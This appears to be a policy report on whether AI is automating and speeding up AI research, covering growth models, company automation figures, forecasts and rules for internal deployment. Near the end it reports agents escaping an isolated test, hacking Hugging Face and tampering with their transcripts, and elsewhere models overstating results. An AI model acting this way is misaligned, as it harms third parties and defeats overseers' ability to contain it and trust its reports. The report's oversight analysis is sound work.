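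### The tenfold speed-up

From Ho and Whitfill's results, Chan and colleagues calculate that fully automated AI research could reach ten times today's pace in about a year and a half. A year of progress at the present rate would then take about five weeks. Their supplement gives the model:

```
growth rate of software efficiency = c × A^(λ − β)
```

Here *A* is software efficiency and *c* is a constant. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ measures how much faster discovery becomes when more researchers work at the same time. The returns to research effort, *r*, are λ / β. Averaging the three areas gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling takes 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months.

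The λ value of 1.40 looks too high. It implies that doubling the number of researchers makes discovery 2.6 times as fast, as if they never got in each other's way and even made each other more productive. Chan and colleagues themselves list duplicated work as an obstacle, and Ord, Tadepalli and other modellers cap λ at 1. If *r* stays at 1.39 but λ is 1, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months instead of 17. The starting pace matters more. Tadepalli's central estimate of efficiency progress implies a doubling time of about nine months, and at that starting pace the speed-up would take nearly three years, even with the original λ.

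The calculation is cautious in starting from today's pace, even though millions of AI researchers would have just joined a few thousand human ones. But the year and a half is counted from full automation, which has not happened yet, and assumes no shortage of data or computing power.

### Why capability and efficiency both matter

Companies will automate research piece by piece, and Tadepalli models that process. In the model, people do the tasks that AI can't, and a fixed stock of chips runs AI on the rest. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is the amount of research each chip produces on those tasks.

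An intelligence explosion requires AI efficiency and capability to both improve fast enough, because a surplus of one can't make up for a shortage of the other. If only efficiency improves, the automated tasks take very little compute, but the tasks that still need humans limit overall progress. If only capability improves, AI can do more of the tasks, but the same AI workforce is spread over all of them.

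Tadepalli estimates the returns to efficiency research by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of research staff. Efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and staff about 2.4-fold, which on a logarithmic scale gives returns of 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07. This is *r* again, measured mainly on the cost of running AI. Doubling cumulative research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the twofold gain needed for the next doubling.

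Capability is harder to measure because nobody has a full list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli uses the "time horizon" measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that an AI completes half the time. It has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46 percent of that growth to software. Based on how the lengths of METR's test tasks vary, Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of the horizon would automate about 60 percent of the work that still needs people. The resulting capability returns are 3.45, far above the threshold of 1. In the model, doubling cumulative research raises the ceiling set by human tasks about elevenfold, and a twofold rise would be enough to meet the threshold.

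The central estimates for capability returns and efficiency returns both exceed 1, but only 49 percent of Tadepalli's 200,000 simulated draws contain an explosion. An explosion requires both returns to exceed 1 in the same draw. Capability returns do so in 85 percent of draws, but efficiency returns do so in only 56 percent. In 37 percent of draws, only efficiency falls short. Its central estimate is so close to 1 that small changes in the data change the result. An explosion occurs in none of the draws with the slowest fifth of efficiency progress, compared with 85 percent of those with the fastest fifth. Tadepalli warns that 49 percent is not a probability. The figure mainly reflects how poorly researchers have measured the fall in the cost of running AI.

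An explosion in this model can also be slow, because Tadepalli requires only that growth keeps accelerating. If *r* were exactly 1.07 and the first doubling took nine months, the idealised series in the table above would take about 17 years to end. A follower would face a very different situation if research sped up tenfold in 17 months, although both cases would count as explosions.

The capability estimate is probably less reliable than its size suggests. It assumes AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none longer, but choosing a research direction may take an expert five minutes and still be beyond AI. The model also never reaches full automation and leaves out the computing power that experiments use.

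### Can more thinking replace experiments?

AI researchers have to test their ideas, and tests need chips. If the number of AI researchers grows a hundredfold while the chips for experiments stay the same, the result depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), between research labour and experiment compute. With equal weights, the standard formula is

```
output = (½ × compute^s + ½ × labour^s)^(1/s),   where s = (σ − 1) / σ
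```

If σ is 2, a hundred times as much labour raises research output about 30-fold, because researchers can design better experiments and skip the unpromising ones. If σ is 0.5, the same increase in labour almost doubles output, and even a million times as much labour would leave output just short of double.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of compute and staff as the relative price of the two changed between 2014 and 2024. Their first model counts raw computing power and gives σ = 2.58, which implies that labour can easily replace compute. Their second counts the experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. It gives −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero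 would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

The opposite answers come from the same trend, in which companies spent a growing share of their budgets on compute. The first model uses the price of a unit of computation, which was falling. Companies were therefore moving towards the cheaper input, as they would if compute could replace staff. The second model uses the price of an experiment at frontier scale, which was rising relative to wages because frontier models grew so quickly. Companies spent more on these experiments even as the price rose, which suggests that they could not do without the experiments.

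We can't tell from the data which model is right. Whitfill and Wu had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They also assumed that research always used a third as much compute as training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption keeps the number of frontier experiments constant in their second model, and they acknowledge that the estimate "could be badly wrong" if the true ratio has changed. Cunningham and colleagues cite a different estimate for 2024, in which OpenAI's experiments used nine times as much compute as its final training runs. The first model is also sensitive to how compute prices are calculated. When Whitfill and Wu use another method, σ falls from 2.58 to 0.89, which crosses the threshold at 1, although they describe the results as qualitatively similar.

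Below that threshold, Whitfill and Wu find that research can't keep accelerating on fixed chips unless ideas become so much easier to find that a constant human staff could also have caused an explosion. A large speed-up may still be possible. In the formula above, with σ at 0.89, a hundred times as much labour would raise output about sevenfold, and no amount of labour could raise it more than a few hundredfold. A σ near zero would prevent even a modest speed-up. How far σ is below 1 therefore matters more to a rival country than whether it is below 1.

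Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have historically reduced the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. This works if researchers keep testing ideas on models of the same ability. If each generation has to run its tests near a more demanding frontier, better algorithms improve the experiments and the frontier model in equal proportion, and the number of frontier experiments stays the same. The bottleneck would ease if researchers kept getting better at using small models to predict how large ones will perform. They already make such predictions to some extent, but the benefit has to keep growing along with the workforce.

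### The time each round takes

Even with enough chips, researchers have to wait for new models to finish training. The equations above leave out this delay because they treat every improvement as immediately usable. At Chan and colleagues' tenfold pace, software efficiency would double about every two weeks. If research could advance only through new models that each took three months to train, each model would have to be about a hundred times as efficient as the last to maintain that pace.

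Developers can get around this by continuing to improve an existing model without retraining it from scratch, or by training more efficiently, so that a model reaches a given level of ability in a shorter run. Nobody knows how far either method can go.

Ord calls the time needed to go once around the loop the generation time. In an old thought experiment by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, AI takes over the work of making computers faster, and each doubling of their speed halves the time to the next. Doublings that take two years, one year, six months and so on add up to infinite speed after four years. Ord's paper shows that if the generation time never falls below some fixed minimum, progress can't become infinite in a finite time, however large the gains per round are, because only finitely many rounds fit into any period.

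Ord thinks a burst of progress in several phases is plausible. Progress first speeds up as machines replace people and the generation time falls. Once the generation time can't fall any further, growth continues at a steady but much higher percentage rate, then eventually levels off. This weakens predictions of a mathematical singularity, though few people took those literally. It offers a follower much less reassurance because, as Ord stresses, a constant tenfold speed-up would mean a decade of ordinary progress every year.

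The analysis also weakens the evidence from *r*. Whether growth runs away depends on returns at every later stage of progress, but researchers can only measure returns over the stages already reached. A value above 1 today is therefore evidence for an explosion but not proof, and a value below 1 doesn't rule one out.

### The loop at present

AI progress hasn't exploded, even though *r* may already be above 1, because the simple test applies only when AI does all the research. For the period before then, Cunningham and colleagues multiply three effects: how much more research effort improves algorithms, how much better algorithms improve AI's capabilities, and how much more capable AI adds to research effort. The loop sustains itself if the product exceeds 1. If the effects were 1.5, 1 and 0.5, for example, the product would be 0.75, and each round would add less than the one before despite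 good returns to research. The third effect grows as AI takes over more of the work.

Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate of whether the loop can sustain itself, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score. Each additional point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Reports of how much AI helps engineers suggest that the gain per point has been about 9 percent since coding agents appeared. By this estimate, the loop was not yet self-sustaining in 2026, but it was getting stronger.

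The gap between 9 and 15 is uncertain. In comments published in a METR research note (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Engineers who finish coding tasks faster also don't necessarily make discoveries faster. Chan and colleagues read the same estimate as a sign that newer systems are probably approaching the threshold.

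An explosion could also be confined to a narrow range of abilities. AI can practise mathematics and programming against quick, automatic checks, so it can generate much of its own training data. In biology it may have to wait for slow and expensive experiments. Internet text is also on course to become too scarce after 2028 to sustain even the current rate of progress. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish the narrow capabilities that improve algorithms, which are all the loop needs, from the broad ones that raise economic output. A leading country could gain a large technical lead but a far smaller economic one if its laboratories quickly made AI more efficient while its hospitals, factories and offices gained much less.

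## How far AI research has been automated and how fast it is speeding up

In July 2026, Cunningham and colleagues judged that the research loop was not yet strong enough to sustain itself. AI companies and outside evaluators have since published better data, but the headline numbers are hard to compare because they measure four different things: the share of code that AI writes, the share of research tasks it completes without help, how much it speeds up researchers, and how much it speeds up AI progress itself. A leader's technical lead grows only if AI progress speeds up, and a company can have AI write nearly all of its code without speeding up AI progress much.

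### Who writes the code

Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of approved code at Anthropic rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 percent in May 2026. According to Fortune (2026), the company's engineers ship about eight times as much code per quarter as they did before 2025.

The 80 percent figure measures how much of the code AI wrote, not how much time it saved. An engineer who spends the day describing a program to an AI and checking the result may save little time, even if the AI writes every line. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed in 2025 that engineers would be less than twice as productive even with AI writing 90 percent of the code, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very little value. Anthropic counts only code that its staff have accepted, which excludes some bad code but not code that nobody needed.

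The eightfold increase in output is more informative. In a July note by Thomas Kwa, METR (2026) calculates what it implies for researchers who used to spend half their time coding. Under a standard economic formula, eight times as much code makes them 8^0.5, or about 2.8, times as productive overall. This estimate barely depends on how easily coding can replace other research work. If the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, coding must have become about 23 times as fast to explain the extra code, and researchers are 2.7 times as productive overall. If the elasticity is 2, coding must have become only about five times as fast, and they are 2.9 times as productive.

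The answer depends much more on whether a line of code is as useful as it used to be. If half of today's lines are padding, useful output has grown only fourfold and the speed-up falls to 2. This is plausible because AI is often wordier than people. METR's *Notes* also describe a test in which project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that had passed automatic checks.

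### Which tasks AI finishes alone

Anthropic also estimates that in August 2026 AI completed 26 percent of its research and development with only high-level human supervision, up from 1 percent in March, according to Chan and colleagues. This measure is closer to what people mean by automation because it covers more than code. But the remaining 74 percent may include the most important decisions, and people still supervise the 26 percent.

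OpenAI measures how often its agents, AI systems that carry out work in many steps, succeed at the tasks its researchers give them. Its November update, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimates that in October, agents working without human help completed 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at 25 percent of tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users.

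The two companies' figures can't be compared because Anthropic's is a share of all research work, while OpenAI's is a success rate among the tasks researchers chose to delegate. If researchers delegate a tenth of their work and the agents complete half of it, AI has done a twentieth of the research. The success rate can rise because researchers learn what not to delegate, or fall because they start delegating harder tasks.

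OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the September report that began the series, explains how OpenAI measured the earlier success rates. An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI excluded cases with uncertain outcomes. More than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output.

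According to the same report, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour by mid-August, whereas before June agents had worked fewer hours than people. But an agent can spend three days on something a person would have finished in an hour or wouldn't have bothered to do. The number of experiments per researcher also reached its highest level since tracking began in January 2025, although OpenAI notes that its computing power had grown significantly too.

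### How much faster researchers work

The cleanest way to measure a researcher's speed-up is to assign tasks at random to be done with or without AI. METR has tried this with software developers, but in February it reported that its newer experiment had become unreliable because more and more developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI (METR, 2026). The people who gain the most from AI are probably the most likely to refuse, so the experiment would understate the gain. METR also found it hard to measure how long a task took when a developer had several agents working at once.

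In a survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working about three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. Both answers can be right if AI mostly speeds up the less valuable work.

Anthropic's staff give higher figures. Their median estimate of their productivity gain was 2 times in February 2026, and a later survey about a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, gave an average of 4 times (Todd, *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*). By November they were informally reporting about 12 times with the company's internal models (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*).

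There are good reasons to discount these answers. Todd points to an earlier METR study in which software engineers greatly overestimated how much AI had helped them. In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research put the real figure at about 1.6 when the staff average was 4. The surveys suggest that the gain is growing, but their estimates of its size could easily be off by a factor of two or more.

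### From faster researchers to faster progress

Even a reliable figure for how much faster researchers work would overstate how much AI progress speeds up, because faster researchers don't get more chips. Cotra converts one speedup into the other in two steps. First, finding better algorithms takes both researchers and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, researchers who work four times as fast find improvements only twice as fast, since √4 = 2. Second, doubling the pace of algorithmic improvement raises the overall pace of AI progress by half, if better algorithms used to provide half of that progress and computing power for training grows as before.

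Applied to the figures above, the same calculation gives the following.

| Speed-up of researchers | Where the figure comes from | Speed-up of algorithmic progress | Speed-up of AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | Greenblatt's estimate, spring 2026 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 2.8 | Eight times as much code | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 4 | Anthropic staff, Mythos Preview | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 12 | Anthropic staff, internal models | 3.5 | 2.2 |

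An eightfold increase in code therefore speeds up AI progress by about a third, assuming the extra code is as useful as the old. Researchers would have to work about nine times as fast to double the pace of AI progress.

The equal weights are a guess. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* puts the speed-up needed to double progress at about five times, which is what the calculation gives if researchers count for two thirds of research output instead of half. If experiments matter more than researchers, the required speed-up is much larger. The compute bottleneck from the previous section therefore matters even before research is fully automated.

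Cotra adds that the required speed-up grows over time. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, but the human staff doesn't grow any faster than before, so AI has to keep making researchers more productive just to maintain the new pace.

### Two years of progress in one

The best evidence on the speed of AI progress itself is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked at the company for more than eleven weeks, with access to internal data and about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models.

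The assessment relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change, and guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of it. On that guess, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast, since 80 percent of the 0.9 increase is about 0.7.

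That result is uncertain, because other reasonable ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowers it to 1.4. METR suggests that the index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make some of the apparent acceleration an artefact, or that other companies tune their models more closely to the tests. If AI is responsible for 80 percent of the acceleration, the conversion above implies that Anthropic's researchers must work about six times as fast to produce a figure of 1.9, but only about 2.7 times as fast to produce 1.4. The lower speedup almost exactly matches Kwa's calculation from the code.

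Progress has also sped up before without much help from AI. Epoch AI finds that the best scores on its index began to grow almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time companies developed reasoning models and put more effort into reinforcement learning, a way of training AI by trial and error. METR's baseline starts in March 2024, so it already includes most of that speed-up. But a similar technical advance could explain part of the more recent speed-up, and METR thinks factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025.

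Outsiders can't check how METR ruled such explanations out, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which outsiders would need to judge whether the acceleration will continue. METR's conclusion still deserves weight, because its staff saw the evidence and some well-informed people had expected much less. Greenblatt, for example, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement).

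Mowshowitz concedes that the models Anthropic had released were consistent with a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace, and that the acceleration becomes hard to deny only once the unreleased models are included. Anthropic said publicly in August that AI had sped up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says the private version of the same report put the central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A rival government without spies or inspectors would have learned of this about four months late.

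### What AI still can't do

External tests of AI's research ability give mixed results. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) had AI design experiments and draw conclusions on eight open-ended research tasks, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task among 24 human experts, and AI's efficiency on this measure has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Choosing good experiments is often expected to be the last part of research that AI masters, so the result weakens one of the main arguments that humans will remain a bottleneck.

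Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) set a harder problem, asking two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, and both models overstated their results. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two questions from unpublished research projects. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers behind the original projects rejected both results. Even the newest models fall short on more ordinary work. In November, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported that it had tested six models on real tasks from its own office, and none met the standard it expects of employees.

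These results are consistent with METR's. AI does well when a task has a clear score and a quick way to check progress, and badly when it has to come up with a new approach or judge its own results honestly. Inside a company, people can supply the ideas and judgement while AI does the building, running and debugging, which can speed up progress a good deal. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

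The tests also lag behind the AI companies' latest models. Epoch AI's October experiment used models that were several months old. Two newer models did better, but they already had information about the human method, so the comparison isn't fair. It is not known how much better the companies' unreleased models would do.

### Is it self-improvement?

One can reasonably object to calling any of this "self-improvement". The phrase suggests a system that redesigns itself, whereas at present one AI model helps a large company build a different one. On this view, the company is improving, and AI is a very good tool it uses. People choose the research priorities at OpenAI and decide whether to train or release a model. The loop is also not new in kind, since engineers have long used computers to design better chips, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge.

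The objection is right about how the work is organised, and people could still become the bottleneck. But it is less informative about how fast a lead will grow in the meantime. If a developer makes two years of progress in one, its rival falls behind just as quickly whether engineers or models produced that progress. This would change if the human share of the remaining work rose and each new model saved researchers less time than the last. The published figures suggest the opposite so far, though they cover only a few months.

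### Forecasts of different things

Published forecasts of when AI research will be automated differ by years, and some of the dates cited as conflicting refer to different events. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher, meaning a system that can advance AI research under human supervision, by March 2028. This date is a company goal, so it reflects ambition as much as expectation.

OpenAI says it has already met an earlier goal of building an "automated research intern" by September 2026. It defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Yet in October its agents completed only about a third of four-to-eight-hour tasks unaided. Both statements can be true, because a system that can do a task may not usually succeed at it. For the same reason, OpenAI could declare success in 2028 while its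 researchers still do much of the work.

Chan and colleagues extrapolate from METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI completes half the time. They estimate that it has doubled about every three months since 2024, and conclude that AI could complete research projects lasting several months by mid-2028. The date doesn't depend much on the exact pace. Anthropic reports that METR measured a horizon of at least 16 hours for Mythos Preview, which appeared in spring 2026. Doubling every three months would raise that to about 8,000 hours by mid-2028, or four years of full-time work. Doubling every 131 days, the slower estimate that Tadepalli uses, would still raise it to about seven months of full-time work.

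Measuring AI progress by task length is the weak point in this evidence. According to Todd, Claude Opus 4.6 could do 14-hour tasks half the time, but its success rate reached 80 percent only for one-hour tasks. A project that fails half the time needs a lot of supervision. The longest task in METR's test took a person 30 hours, so claims about months-long projects go far beyond what METR has tested. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure.

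Some extrapolations give earlier dates. Mowshowitz cites one by Todd, based on Anthropic's internal data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and automates nearly all of it by the end of that year. Such results depend heavily on the choice of curve. A straight line through Anthropic's figures of 1 percent in March and 26 percent in August reaches 100 percent in late 2027. The S-shaped curve typical of new technologies passes 90 percent around the start of 2027. Neither curve accounts for the possibility that the last tasks are much harder than the first. A simple model that METR published in February 2026, before most of this evidence existed, predicts 99 percent automation in about 2032.

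Forbes Australia reported that Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, warned in November 2026 of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". His warning implies very capable AI by 2029, but it is a forecast of people losing control, not of research being automated. A takeover could follow from research that is only partly automated, and might not happen even if research were fully automated.

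The latest dates come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), in which experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests) estimated when AI would outperform nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median answer was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. An AI that could do all AI research but not a good barrister's job would not qualify, so these dates are compatible with automated research in 2028. They are much harder to reconcile with an intelligence explosion in 2028, because AI that improved that quickly would probably learn the other occupations well before 2047. Someone who expects automated research in 2028 and also accepts these later dates must expect either that automation will speed up AI progress only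 weakly or that the resulting gains will be narrow.

The institute polled its panel in April and May, months before METR's assessment, and forecasters of this kind have recently been too cautious. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of AI forecasts. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd, who was more bullish than most, predicted that models would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by the end of the year, but they reached 94 percent by September.

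That record is a reason to move the panel's dates earlier and OpenAI's goal slightly later, but it doesn't show by how much. Todd scored predictions about sales and test results over a year or two. AI has a clear goal in those areas, but the speed of automation now depends largely on research tasks without one.

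## Rules aimed at automated AI research

If AI systems are speeding up AI research, governments may want to slow it down or at least measure its pace. They have few ways to do either. They can regulate chips when they cross borders and products when they are sold, but an AI company can use an improved model to help develop its successor without shipping or selling anything.

When a company releases a model, customers complain, researchers test it and journalists write about it, so a regulator learns about the model even if the company stays silent. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that a model used only by the company's own staff produces none of these signals. It may also have fewer safeguards than the public version, since companies often give their researchers "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request. An internal model may also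 be able to edit code and start training runs.

### Rules that wait for a release

In June 2026 an American executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). If a company uses a new model in its own research for four months before selling it, a government that first sees the model 30 days before the sale has missed three months of research. If the company never sells the model, the government may never see it. The framework might cover internal use, but outsiders can't check. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the White House announced the framework without publishing it.

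The government also used a much stronger power that month, export controls. According to Lawfare, the Commerce Department invoked them on June 12 to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare describes the result as a licensing system in practice, although the executive order disclaims any licensing requirement.

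The withdrawal shows that the American government can take a model off the market without a new law. But this is a poor way to slow automated research, because the developer's own researchers may still be able to use the model, and the withdrawal may even free chips for them. A long withdrawal would eventually slow research by cutting the income that pays for more chips, but this one lasted 19 days.

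### What existing laws require

Three American states and the European Union have laws that cover more than the release of an AI model. The dates for New York come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), and those for Illinois come from Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

| Law | In force | Requirements that bear on internal use | Main gaps |
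|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Public safety framework that covers internal use, confidential quarterly risk summaries, incident reports within 15 days | No definition of "extensive" use, no independent check |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Much the same, plus registration of developers and incident reports within 72 hours | As in California, and no whistleblower protection |
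| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Annual independent audits of large developers | Audits begin only in 2028 |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | August 2025 | Risk assessment throughout a model's life, reports of serious incidents | Developers judge which changes matter, and detailed reports depend on market release |

The Californian and New York laws require large developers to review their risk assessments before they release a frontier model or "use it extensively internally". Neither law defines extensive use. It could depend on the number of users, the hours of use or the share of research that AI does. Anthropic estimates that AI completed 26 percent of the company's research in August with little supervision. It would be hard to dispute that this is extensive use, but the company is the first to judge whether it is.

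Developers also decide which changes to a model they must disclose between quarterly summaries. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that a company assesses in January and then adjusts every day in February. By March it may be much more capable, even though no single change was big enough to report. At METR's estimate of Anthropic's recent pace, a quarter brings about six months of progress at the old rate. At the tenfold pace that Chan and colleagues consider possible after full automation, a quarter would bring two and a half years of progress, and even New York's 72 hours would bring a month. The regulator can't check the quarterly summary against the underlying test results, because both laws require only summaries.

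New York's fines for a first violation reach $1 million. OpenAI and Anthropic together took in about that much every five minutes in July, based on Todd's figure of $100 billion in combined annualised revenue that month.

European law may reach further. The AI Act covers systems that a company puts into service for its own use, and Kwon and Casper argue that its research exemption is too narrow to cover AI that speeds up the development of commercial models. They also cite a recital under which a model counts as placed on the market once its developer builds it into a system put into service this way. Yet they expect regulators to receive little more than a high-level description of safety procedures for models that stay inside a company, because the detailed reports are tied to placing a model on the market. These two readings are hard to reconcile, and nobody has tested either. Even the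 broader reading concerns use within the EU, so it gives Europe little power over a model that researchers in California run in an American data centre.

One of the plainest official warnings this autumn came through securities law, which requires companies that sell shares to the public to disclose risks to investors. *AI #193* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's amended filing warned it might "imminently" meet its own policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. The warning reached rivals and regulators only because Anthropic was selling shares.

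### From reporting to speed limits

Chan and colleagues propose a much longer list of measures, ranging from reporting, which does not interfere with the feedback loop, to limits on how fast AI may improve. The co-authors include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, so the list has some support inside the companies it would apply to.

Governments could start by requiring companies to report the same indicators of automation. Chan and colleagues want figures on the share of research contributions that come from AI, the pace of algorithmic progress and how companies divide research spending between staff, experiments and AI researchers. The spending figures would help settle whether a shortage of chips for experiments will hold back an intelligence explosion. Reporting doesn't slow AI research, but it gives others more time to respond. Voluntary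 reporting is faster than legislation. California's law took effect about three months after the governor signed it, and New York's will have taken about a year. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gave figures for AI's share of research, the oversight of AI agents and the allocation of computing power.

The British government's AI Security Institute has so far offered guidance on automated AI research. Its *Technical primer*, from November 2026, covers steps developers could take and evidence that would help governments and the public keep track. It warns that AI could advance faster than people can measure its capabilities and test safeguards. It also uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only for full automation, with no human intervention. A reporting rule triggered by this definition would take effect too late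 to give any warning.

Outside audits would make the companies' figures more credible. When METR assessed Anthropic, Anthropic decided what material to remove, but METR had the right to disclose that material had been removed and whether its findings depended on it. A law could instead send the full report to a regulator and keep it from competitors. In Illinois, about a year and a half will have passed between the law's signing and the first year of required audits, which suggests how long a new regime needs. Permanent inspectors would notice changes sooner than annual auditors would. Chan and colleagues compare them to the inspectors the American nuclear regulator stations at power plants, and Anthropic says it will embed evaluators from several organisations.

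Evaluation before internal use is the mildest measure that slows the loop itself, because it delays every round. Suppose that each new model takes three months and doubles the efficiency of research software. Four rounds a year make the software sixteen times as efficient. If an evaluation adds a month to each round, only three rounds fit in a year, and the gain is eightfold. If training later takes only one month, the same evaluation cuts twelve rounds to six, and the gain from about 4,000-fold to 64-fold. A fixed review period therefore slows research only a little now but would slow it far more during an explosion. The actual slowdown would be smaller than in this example, because developers could keep using the previous model during the review and improve it in small steps that don't trigger a new one. Few organisations can do these evaluations at present, which is another constraint.

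Isolation would keep automated research systems on networks disconnected from the outside world. It mainly reduces the damage that AI can do, and it slows research only where the work needs outside data or tools. In July, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately on cybersecurity tests coordinated through an improvised message board, got onto the internet and broke into the AI company Hugging Face, according to Chan and colleagues. They also tried to tamper with their own transcripts. A developer could probably disconnect a test environment within weeks, but the incident shows that a supposedly isolated environment may not actually be isolated. Isolation also makes research results and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) harder to steal, which benefits a leader and would make a follower that relies on copying fall further behind.

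Governments could also limit the size of the automated workforce by setting conditions for scaling up, such as adequate monitoring before a company gives more of its research to AI. Regulators would need to know which computing jobs are research, and data-centre operators would need a way to pause those jobs without shutting down everything else. Neither is routine yet. California is already considering a blunter measure, a power to shut AI down, which it proposed in November, according to Way Into AI's *What mattered · week 47* (2026). The same week's news included OpenAI's first "High" rating for self-improvement.

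The strongest rule is a limit on how much AI may improve in a given period. It restricts the feedback loop's output directly, whatever produced the improvement. If effective compute could grow no more than tenfold a year, roughly its recent pace, a six-month lead would continue to mean having about 3.2 times as much effective compute, instead of rising to 32 times as much during a burst of automated research. But the limit requires a metric of improvement that competitors accept, and they still disagree about what it should be.

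### Perplexity as a yardstick

In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. By November, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman had called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, in *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and that a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. Altman and Brockman don't say where that limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

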